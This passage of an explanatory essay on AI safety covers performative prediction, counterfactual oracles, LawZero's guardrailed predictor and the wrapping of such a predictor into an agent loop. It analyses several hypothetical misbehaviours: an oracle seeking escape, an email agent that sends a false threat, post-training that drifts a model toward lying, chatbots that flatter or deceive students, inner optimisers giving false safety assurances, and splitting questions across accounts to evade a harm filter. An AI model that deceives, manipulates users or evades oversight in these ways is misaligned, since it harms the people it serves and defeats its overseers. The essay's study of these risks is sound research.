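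Learners almost never developed this strategy under ordinary training, which adjusts a learner to reduce its current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and a program periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often learned to make the false prediction, even though error was measured the same way as before.

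In another test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now, but cooperating gains it a full point on the next turn. A learner that ignores the future should defect, and with ordinary training it did. Population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, even though Krueger and colleagues had set it to ignore future rewards and had added no outer selection. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate on turns when it was receiving the reward for its previous cooperation, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current move. Developers therefore can't assume that a system will ignore the future just because they set the algorithm to do so.

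Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Learners trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than those trained ordinarily, but they also changed the audience faster. When the two groups were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training changed the audience more only above 60% accuracy, so the extra effect appeared only in fairly capable learners. Moving learners between copies of their environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier influence, largely stopped the steering in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

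These learners were tiny, and the researchers had built the opportunities for influence into the environments, so we can't infer from the results how often large models steer. But the results show that an outer round of selection can produce steering in a system whose inner training doesn't reward it. A company runs a similar selection process when it releases several versions of a model and keeps the one that performs best with users.

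### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes the thing predicted, is the hardest case for a predictor that has no preference among outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a respected forecaster publishes a probability q that depositors will run on a bank. If q is below 0.5, depositors stay fairly calm and the chance of a run is 0.2. If q is 0.5 or higher, they panic and the chance is 0.99.

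| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Does the forecast match? | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | No | 0.592 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | No | 0.515 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.056 |

Log loss is a standard penalty for forecasts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. For the two forecasts that match their own effects, the expected losses are

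$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx 0.500$

$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$

A forecaster rewarded for realised accuracy therefore cuts its expected loss by almost 90% if it publishes 0.99 and causes the run. Its track record would not reveal this, because either forecast is correct once published. It can make this choice without disliking the bank, as long as it understands that panic is more predictable than calm. For a forecaster with this reward, better causal understanding makes the harmful choice easier to find.

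In Bengio and colleagues' remedy, the system queries the predictor for P(run | do(publish q)) at many values of q, instead of asking it which forecast to publish. A correct predictor outputs 0.2 when q is below 0.5 and 0.99 otherwise. Training scores each output by how closely it matches the posterior, and this score doesn't depend on which forecast anyone publishes. The scaffold then searches for values of q that equal the predictor's output for that q, and finds 0.2 and 0.99. It chooses between them by a rule that people have written and can inspect. If the rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, the scaffold publishes 0.2.

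The system as a whole now prefers calm to panic, but the preference is in a line of code that an auditor can read. Someone still has to write a good rule, and in some cases there is no good forecast to choose. Suppose a health ministry imposes restrictions only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 0.5, that restrictions always prevent the outbreak, and that without them it always happens. Any forecast above 0.5 makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. The scaffold is supposed to choose the forecast closest to the true chance that results from it, but the closest it can find is 0.5, which makes the true chance 1. Publishing two conditional forecasts, one with restrictions and one without, would be more useful.

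The remedy also depends on correctly answering questions about unpublished forecasts. If earlier forecasts were all reassuring, the records may not show what effect an alarming one would have. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these questions accurately is an open problem.

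### Oracles that predict as if nobody will read the answer

Designers of oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, have long worried about answers that change the world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) pessimistically assume that an oracle is extremely intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and can always find an answer that would persuade people to let it out. They propose a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. At all other times, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has been shut down with a reward of zero.

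The oracle gets a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gets no reward for an answer that persuades people to release the oracle. It does best by reporting the expected value of the quantity in question, given that nobody sees its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its predictions, but when people did read them, profits were 30% higher than predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast, one that would still be correct after people read it, would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5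 = 10.5.

A counterfactual oracle is therefore most useful when publishing its answer changes little, or when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. It also needs questions whose answers an automated system can check. It can't usefully predict whether a treatment will work unless someone tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then account for the effect of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the model that the oracle plans with, so no real answer has to be hidden.

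Asking about each possible forecast, as in the bank example, gives more information because it also covers what happens after people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle still maximises a reward and would prefer to escape, but the design removes its reason to use its answers to do so. LawZero's approach also differs in that Bengio and colleagues hope to train a predictor that never develops such preferences.

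### Can better scoring remove the incentive?

Another approach still rewards forecasters based on what happens but changes how the reward is calculated. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that asking for conditional forecasts is not enough to ensure honesty. Suppose a hospital asks how likely patients are to recover under each of two treatments and will use whichever gets the higher forecast. The true figures are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the hospital chooses the first treatment and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for the first treatment, the hospital chooses the second, so the false forecast is never tested. The expected error also falls to about 0.19, because recovery under the second treatment is easier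 to predict.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general guarantee correct forecasts when forecasts influence events. One remedy they discuss is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The hospital's forecaster would then gain by recommending the better treatment. This aligns the forecaster's interests with the decision-maker's, but it gives the forecaster a goal, which LawZero wants to avoid.

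Another remedy is to score only the gap between a forecast and the probabilities it brings about. The expected log losses of 0.500 for a forecast of 0.2 and 0.056 for a forecast of 0.99 come entirely from the unpredictability of the bank run. Neither forecast has a gap, so both get a perfect score. The forecaster no longer gains by causing panic, but it also gains nothing by preventing it, so someone still has to choose which forecast to issue. Boeken and colleagues' estimators also need at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a bank may fail only once.

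*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. They can't all benefit when an outcome becomes easier for everyone to predict. The paper presents this as a way around an earlier proof that conditional forecasts from a single forecaster can't reliably lead to the best decision.

The hospital example also shows a weakness in LawZero's remedy. When the scaffold publishes 0.2, events can test only the predictor's answer about publishing 0.2. If its answer about publishing 0.4 is wrong, no one will find out. Consequence invariance removes the reward for deliberately false answers about unpublished forecasts, which is an advantage over rewarding realised accuracy, but it doesn't help anyone notice unintentional errors in those answers.

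### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

Even if nothing rewards steering, training might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues put a limit on the probability of this. They begin with a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if using it, with a filter that blocks answers it expects to be harmful, would raise the odds of the event by more than a chosen amount compared with a system that never answers. At any step of training,

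$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$

The predictors that a network could become can be sorted into bands by loss, which here measures how far their answers are from the posterior. When the networks start out at random, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these shares. Training may raise the share within a band, but by a factor of at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

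The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is no larger than the product, so the average across all bands can't be larger either. It is harder to show that the two quantities are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor that checks its replies to approve 100 harmful replies to each user. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network are often far from independent. If the network learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, that mistake could produce most of the 10,000 errors.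 If it had a 1% chance of learning that, the chance of disaster would be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20000}$.

The argument about training is stronger than the one about rarity. Accurate networks are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them because the loss guides it toward them. Among predictors with equal loss, a consequence-invariant process does not directly favour the dangerous ones. It could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that affects training, such as the shape of the loss around them. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to be modest. An appendix gives a sharper bound, in which the chance of danger falls exponentially as the number of ways to be wrong grows, but the bound is much weaker if the loss barely penalises harmful errors.

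| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if training can raise the dangerous share only by a limited factor | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Supported by an informal argument |
| Training raises their share by only a small factor | Assumed, because no signal rewards it |
| The network approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
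| A system with the same filter and the exact posterior would be safe enough | Assumed |

In practice, no one can calculate either quantity in the bound. Drawing random networks wouldn't help much, because practically none would be as accurate as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't confirm the claim by finding none. For now, the theorem states what would have to be true for training to be safe, but it doesn't give a probability for a real system.

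### What could still go wrong?

A network can contain an inner optimiser, a process that pursues goals its training never rewarded. It could answer almost every question honestly and give a false assurance of safety only when that would advance its goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would still need many coordinated errors, and that a fixed share of the training questions must concern harm so that these errors raise the loss. They add that the predictor has no memory of earlier questions, which makes long plans harder. The lack of memory is a limited safeguard, because the same weights produce every answer and a goal stored in them could coordinate the answers. A few lies among billions of answers would also raise the average loss very little. The argument against inner optimisers therefore depends mainly on the unproved claim that dangerous predictors are rare among those with equal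 loss.

The predictor might also encode knowledge that it doesn't put into words. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge. In LawZero's partial solution, the Explainer states the reasons behind an answer in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent and the loss will rise. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could still encode knowledge that no sentence captures. They argue that their bound covers this case too, since hidden knowledge does harm only if it leads to a pattern of wrong answers. That is reasonable, but it makes their case depend even more on the same claim about rarity.

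Neither of LawZero's 2026 accounts reports a full-scale system. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing each component at increasing scales. The predictor is supposed to start from random weights, because an existing language model would carry over its tendency to imitate. LawZero would therefore have to match current models' abilities using a new kind of data and a new training objective. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized text contains everything needed to predict the next word as well as a language model does, but they haven't shown that training can achieve this. They suggest retraining an existing language model with their method as an early test of whether it improves safety and reasoning.

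The bound does not cover honest mistakes, because it measures danger by the posterior rather than the truth. Suppose the data contain no case of a forecast starting a bank run. The predictor might then estimate that publishing a forecast of 0.6 would leave the chance of a run unchanged. If the scaffold relied on this estimate and published the forecast, depositors would panic just as they would if the system had been selecting forecasts to cause a run. Better causal understanding would reduce this danger.

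The bound doesn't cover misuse either. The bank's rival could ask which forecast would start a run, and an honest predictor would answer that any figure of 0.5 or more would. Fornasiere and colleagues propose restricting access, rejecting questions about how agents behave, and using a second copy of the system to screen out harmful requests. But depositors are agents, so a strict ban on questions about agents' behavior would also turn away a regulator who asked the same question to prevent the run.

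## What turns a causal predictor into an agent?

Anyone with a predictor that correctly answers questions about interventions can build an agent around it with a short program. The program supplies a goal, uses the predictor's probabilities to choose an action, and carries the action out.

### A loop around the predictor

The program repeats five steps:

1. List the actions the system could take now.
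2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the system takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe what happens and add it to the record.
5. Start again, unless the system has reached the goal or run out of time.

If G is the goal, $h_t$ the record so far and Q the predictor's output, the program chooses

$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q(G \mid h_t, do(a))$

Suppose a software company wants a clinic to renew its contract by Friday and connects the program to its email account. The program can send a reminder, which has a 0.2 chance of working, or offer a discount, which has a 0.55 chance. It can also falsely tell the clinic's manager that the company will delete her patient records unless she renews. This threat has a 0.7 chance of working, so the program sends it.

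The predictor has no preference for this result. It would give the same three probabilities to an investigator trying to prevent fraud. If a rival changed the goal to stopping the renewal, the same probabilities would lead the program to send the reminder, which fails 80% of the time. This is an example of Theorem 3 of Richens and Everitt, since one causal model works for any payoff. The third step makes the program goal-directed, and the email account gives it affordances. The combination also meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it would switch to the discount if threats stopped working.

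The system is more effective when it can observe the result and try again than when it chooses only once. Suppose the company forbids lies and the manager turns down the first discount. The program can then try another offer. If each offer has the same 0.55 chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 91% of the time.

The first step, listing the possible actions, is hard. Nobody can list every possible email, so something has to propose a manageable number. LawZero's Explainer does this for explanations, and an ordinary language model could do it for actions. Long plans add to the problem, since 20 options at each of ten steps make about ten trillion sequences. A good causal model predicts the outcome of each sequence correctly but doesn't reduce the number of sequences. The chance of eventual success also depends on what the program does later, so the predictor has to forecast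 the program's own choices.

### Checking each action for harm

Bengio and colleagues call their filter for harmful answers a guardrail. It compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If the harmful event that the designers specified has probability $p_a$ when the system acts and $p_0$ when it abstains, the excess log-odds of harm are

$\Delta = \ln\dfrac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \ln\dfrac{p_0}{1-p_0}$

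and the guardrail blocks the output if Δ reaches a threshold α. The formal rule covers the release of predictions, but the same test can screen actions. Suppose α is 1 and the reminder adds no risk.

| Action | Chance of renewal | Chance of harm | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| Offer a discount | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.70 | Allowed |
| Make a false threat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 3.75 | Blocked |

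The program now offers the discount. A threshold of 1 lets an action multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7, so if the starting risk is 1%, the guardrail blocks any action that raises it to about 2.7% or more.

This works only if abstaining is safe. If the clinic's old software were about to fail, doing nothing might carry a 20% risk of harm. The false threat, at 30%, would then have an excess of only 0.54 and would pass. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis, and an agent needs a cautious default action to fall back on. The designers must also choose the right harmful event. If they counted only physical injuries, the threat might pass because it injures nobody. Bengio and colleagues call this choice a very difficult question and don't resolve it.

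The estimates of harm have to be accurate too. If the predictor put the risk of the false threat at 2.5%, the excess would be 0.93 and the program would send it. A wide search makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the program considers 10,000 deceptive emails and the predictor badly underestimates the harm from one in every thousand, so that about ten pass the guardrail. The program then picks the most effective email that remains, and if lies tend to work better than honest offers, it will probably pick one of those ten. This can happen even if the predictor's errors are entirely accidental.

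Small risks can also add up. If ten actions in a row each double the odds of harm, each one passes, but together they raise the risk from 1% to about 91%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a further condition on the whole sequence of outputs, and suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget. They leave the safety of agents built on their predictor to future work.

### How text predictors became agents

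Developers of language models took a different route, which puts much of the goal-directedness inside the model. A model trained to predict text gives a probability for each possible next word. To write something, an ordinary program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is already a loop, but it selects what a person would be likely to write, whether or not that would achieve anything. Fornasiere and colleagues note that the imitation can still look like an agent's behaviour, especially when the context sets a goal.

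Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model imitates salespeople who, when dealing with the clinic, send a reminder 60% of the time, offer a discount 35% and lie 5%. The developers let the model make many attempts, keep only those that ended in a renewal, and train it to imitate them. If it imitates them perfectly, each round multiplies each action's share by its chance of success and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

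| | Reminder | Discount | False threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| After 1 round | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| After 5 rounds | 1% | 67% | 32% |
| After 10 rounds | under 1% | 39% | 61% |

Nobody told this model to lie, and no line of code compares the three actions. The preference for renewals is now in the network's weights, where an auditor can't simply read it as she could read the third step of the loop.

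Real post-training is more complicated but works on the same principle. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to decide when and how to use external tools. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two training stages. A model first imitates demonstrations of tool use, which in one project covered more than 16,000 real software interfaces. It is then rewarded for good outcomes and learns by trial and error which tools to use and when.

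After such training, the program around the model can be very simple. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a script that contained no method for solving any task. The script sent prompts, checked whether the session had ended and, if not, told the model to continue. The model did all the reasoning and chose every action. The same script ran mazes, practical command-line tasks, and games with unexplained rules from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

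Small changes to the scaffold still affected performance. Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage the model to stop and report when it was stuck, and the script then restated the goal and resumed the run. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, and most maze scores also rose, but results on the command-line tasks were mixed. The runs also used more computation, which may account for some of the gains.

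A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 did even better, although it gave the model no extra facts about the games. Rodionov recovered between 34% and 60% of that scaffold's advantage by having the script, instead of the model, restart a game after a loss. The model's instructions already included the relevant rule, but the model didn't use it reliably. These experiments can't show how well a pure predictor would work in a simple loop, because post-training had already turned both models into agents.

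Agents can now attempt some of the post-training themselves. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to raise the test score of a language model that can only predict text. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and debugged training code and downloaded data to make a small model better at programming. Raising a test score is much easier than giving a model a lasting goal. But as agents improve at this work, turning a predictor into an agent will take less human expertise.

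### The tool AI debate

People were arguing about whether advanced AI would consist of tools or agents long before language models worked well as either. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an AI safety organisation for neglecting the distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or reject. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool only reports it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and he expected advanced AI to be a tool by default.

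The separation still partly applies. A company can run a language model as a chatbot that only displays text, or connect the same model to its email and files. But in an agent like Rodionov's, calculation and action alternate inside one model, and the only simple way to turn it back into a tool is to take away its means of acting. Karnofsky's expectation about the default has proved less accurate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer scaffolds that let their models edit files and run commands, and *PostTrainBench* uses all three.

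Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, replied that a powerful tool would need most of the same parts as an agent. It would have to work out what the user wanted, model the world, search for plans and explain them. He expected each part to be hard to make safe, whether or not the system carried out its own plans. An unaided person might be unable to check a superhuman planner's plan. Rewarding the system for explanations that users found convincing would also create an incentive to mislead them.

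Language models have since learned to interpret requests and explain plans fairly well without anyone first defining those tasks mathematically, so that part of the problem has turned out easier than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. His worry about explanations looks much stronger. Training on people's ratings gives models an incentive to tell users what they want to hear, which a chatbot can do without any tools. Bengio and colleagues cite this tendency, called sycophancy, as a present-day example of misalignment.

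The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The overseer may eventually make the results worse too. In chess contests between teams that each combined humans and programs, humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes. Gwern adds that people usually want a result, such as being at their destination, rather than advice on how to get it, such as directions.

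Developers' investment in agents fits this prediction better than Karnofsky's. But the pressure to remove people varies with the task. If a drug trial lasts two years and a person takes one day to approve it, removing that person saves about 0.1% of the time. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and notes that the researcher Eric Drexler expected specialised tools to outcompete agents economically anyway.

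Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find where on a line the answer to a question changes from no to yes, to within one part in a thousand. It needs on the order of a thousand tests at random points, but only about ten if it chooses each point to halve the remaining range. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it is about abilities, not risks.

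Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a program, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. A system can make such choices well without preferring any outcome in the outside world, so these examples aren't evidence against a disinterested predictor. Language models also acquired much of their general knowledge by predicting text, before developers trained them to act. Gwern acknowledges that GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well. More experience doesn't always help, either. When Rodionov gave agents seven tutorial mazes before the one that counted, GPT-5.5 did worse than it had without them. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited at the lower of two effort settings but had mixed results at the higher one.

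### When the plan itself is dangerous

A system that only answers questions can still produce a dangerous plan. LawZero's critic gives the example of asking the Scientist AI how to cure cancer. The answer might be a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do the research. The predictor wouldn't have to want such an agent to exist. If someone asks which plan is most likely to cure cancer, and a capable agent would be the most effective researcher, the honest answer will include building one.

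People might approve the plan without understanding it. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* says that driving directions are probably harmless, but that people who follow big, complicated directions for something important could unknowingly help cause a disaster. Advanced AI would also be most useful for these complicated, important plans. Asking for a summary may not help, because the summary could leave out a drawback that matters to people, as Gwern notes.

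LawZero's answer is to restrict access and the questions users can ask. Its ban on questions about agents would, for example, stop a user from getting dangerous instructions by asking what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Fornasiere and colleagues would also let the public ask questions only in "fact mode", the wording used in the training data only for known information.

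Fact mode alone would not stop anyone from building the loop, because every question in it, such as "If the company sends this email, will the clinic renew?", has a true or false answer. The ban on questions about agents would block that question, since the manager is an agent, but not a question about whether heating a mixture increases the yield of some compound. A user could ask hundreds of such questions and use a program to assemble the answers into a plan.

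The harm filter would then have to recognise the plan from its parts. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to use earlier questions as well as the current one. This would help if all the questions came from one account, but a user could spread them across several. Strict limits on access are therefore more dependable than rules about wording, but they keep out people who would use the predictor well.

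### How much does understanding lower the cost of agency?

Causal understanding makes agency easier to obtain because a causal model is a hard-to-build part of a capable agent, but the other parts still take work. Rodionov's agents failed to use useful information they had, and in ACED, models that answered causal questions equally well differed greatly in how often they repaired faults. How much work remains depends on the task. For the clinic's contract, which has few options and quick feedback, a programmer with an accurate predictor could write the rest in an afternoon. For a long research project, someone would also need a good way to propose and search through plans.

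People decide whether to do that work, and who decides varies. Developers choose what to reward in post-training, and businesses choose which tools to connect. Anyone who could send LawZero's predictor enough unrestricted questions would be able to make that decision for it. If a developer published a predictor's weights, anyone with suitable hardware could add a loop and leave out the guardrail.

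People often turn a predictor into an agent without making a single, distinct decision to do so. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing this when he automates his own work. He first writes something that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. A predictor with better causal understanding would become reliable sooner, which would give people more reason to add agency and also make it easier to add. The administrator said he had learned to automate this way without causing damage only after long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

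## When does knowing what moves people become manipulation?

In the clinic example, the predictor estimated that a false threat had a 0.7 chance of securing the renewal, and the program around it sent the threat. Most people would say that the program, not the predictor, manipulated the manager, although the predictor contained the knowledge of what would move her. So knowing what influences people can't be enough for manipulation. Doctors, teachers and salespeople all know a good deal about it, but only some of them manipulate anyone.

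*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how each influences people. Rational persuasion offers a person facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if they withstand her scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it interferes with their thinking. Any harm from what they then believe or do is additional.

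### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four ideas in existing definitions of manipulation. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Its influence is *covert* to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them, and *harmful* if they would have been better off without it.

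The false threat has all four. The program gains a renewal and has compared the threat with the alternatives. The manager doesn't know the threat is empty, and she loses money and peace of mind. A genuine threat to delete the records would instead be coercion, because it would take away her acceptable options but leave her reasoning intact.

Other cases are less clear. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets work on smokers' emotions, and most smokers learn nothing new from them. But the pictures do this openly, and Carroll and colleagues don't think they are clearly manipulative. People can also manipulate with true statements, for example by telling a friend about recent plane crashes to keep him from flying.

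Each of the four ideas is also hard to measure. A system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data or training to discover what behavior is rewarded. Whether a system counts as covert depends on what people must be unaware of, which could be its method, its training or its existence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system, and people's opinions change anyway. If a news recommender's readers become more partisan, someone has to estimate how partisan they would have become without it, and then decide whether the difference is bad.

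### From a message to a belief to a click

A causal influence diagram makes the idea of an incentive precise. Suppose a student shows a chatbot an essay with a serious flaw. The chatbot gives either an honest or a flattering reply, and the student clicks a button to approve or disapprove. In the diagram, the reply is the decision, the student's belief about her essay is an ordinary variable, and her approval is the training reward. Arrows run from the reply to her belief and from her belief to her approval.

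Let half of students still think their essay is good after an honest reply, and three quarters after a flattering one. Students who think their essay is good approve of the reply 80% of the time, and the others 40%. The approval rates are then

$P(\text{approve} \mid do(\text{honest})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$

$P(\text{approve} \mid do(\text{flatter})) = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$

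The system gains ten percentage points by changing what students believe. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, also writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, call this an instrumental control incentive. In their graphs, a variable can carry such an incentive only if it is the reward itself or lies on a path that follows the arrows from the decision to the reward. The student's mood before she opened the chat also affects her approval, but no arrow leads from the message to that mood, so the system cannot control it.

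Everitt and colleagues explain what the incentive means in behaviour by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through the belief, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the reward, the system has an incentive to control the belief. Here, switching the first copy from honest to flattering raises approval from 60% to 70%.

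An incentive to control a belief isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the developers reward the chatbot for the quality of the student's next draft. A student who thinks her essay is already good won't revise it, so her belief still lies on the path to the reward, but now the system gets more reward by making her see the flaw. Carroll and colleagues give the similar case of a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises and would be useless if it didn't try to change what students know. The diagram therefore shows where to look for manipulation, but someone still has to check which beliefs the incentive favors and how the system acts on it.

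The test also requires the right diagram, which is hard to draw for a language model. As of 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no attempt to do so. It is often unclear where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin, and the model may not divide up the world as people do.

A system can also change beliefs without gaining anything from it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses "impact incentive" for any tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence earns reward or is only a side effect. A program that reports blood-test results will upset some patients even if nothing in its training depends on their feelings.

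### Intent and deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines intent causally, to separate what a system aims at from its side effects. Roughly, a system intends an effect if guaranteeing that effect in advance would remove its reason for acting as it did. Suppose three quarters of students were guaranteed to think their essays good whichever reply they got. An honest reply would then also win 70% approval, and the chatbot would have no reason to flatter. This would show that it had been flattering students in order to make them think their essays were good. If it had flattered only because flattering replies are shorter and its training penalised length, it would still flatter despite the guarantee, and the students' belief would be a side effect.

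Their definition of deception builds on this. A system deceives someone if it intentionally causes her to believe something false that the system itself doesn't believe. They judge what a program believes by how it acts, to avoid guessing at its inner life. A chatbot that praises the essay to the student but marks it down when a teacher asks for a grade is acting as though the essay were bad.

A chatbot that can't spot the essay's flaw may send the same praise, but that is an honest mistake. A system that gets better at judging essays can therefore go from error to deception while giving the same reply. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation, because people can also manipulate one another without creating false beliefs.

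Other definitions of intent require the system to know more. Ashton's most basic definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, borrows from criminal law and requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. The foresight requirement matters for systems that learn to manipulate people without knowing how the manipulation works.

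### Three chatbots that could flatter

Three hypothetical chatbots that comment on students' essays show how much manipulation depends on knowledge and how much on reward. The *planner* knows how flattery changes beliefs, and its developers reward approval. The *assessor* knows just as much, but its training rewards only agreement with the grades teachers gave to a fixed set of old essays. The *trial learner* has no model of students. It tries replies with and without flattery and keeps whichever kind gets more approval.

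| Chatbot | Knows how flattery works | Training rewards | Reply it settles on | If students stop liking flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Approval | Flattering | Changes its reply as soon as it learns why |
| Assessor | Yes | Agreement with old grades | Honest | Carries on as before |
| Trial learner | No | Approval | Flattering | Flatters until new trials go badly |

After 1,000 trials of each reply, the trial learner will have counted about 600 approvals for honesty and 700 for flattery. The standard error of the difference is

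$\sqrt{\dfrac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000} + \dfrac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.021$

so the gap of 0.1 is nearly five times the error, and the chance of picking the wrong winner is around one in a million. Even 100 trials of each would point to flattery about 93% of the time.

Manipulation therefore doesn't require causal understanding. The trial learner discovers the effect of two actions on one outcome by trying both. But it couldn't predict the effect of any change it hadn't tried, and it doesn't represent the belief that makes its flattery work.

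Whether the trial learner *intends* to manipulate anyone depends on the definition of intent, though the student ends up with the same false belief either way. By Ashton's test it doesn't intend the false belief, because it doesn't foresee any effect on beliefs. By a test of adaptation like Kenton and colleagues' it probably does, because it would stop flattering if it were retrained with students who found flattery annoying. The difference could matter in law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* links intent to the Act's concern with techniques that a system uses "purposefully", and adopts a broad notion of intent that doesn't require humanlike reasoning. A philosopher whom Carroll and colleagues cite suggests that a human manipulator needs only to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means, which describes the trial learner fairly well.

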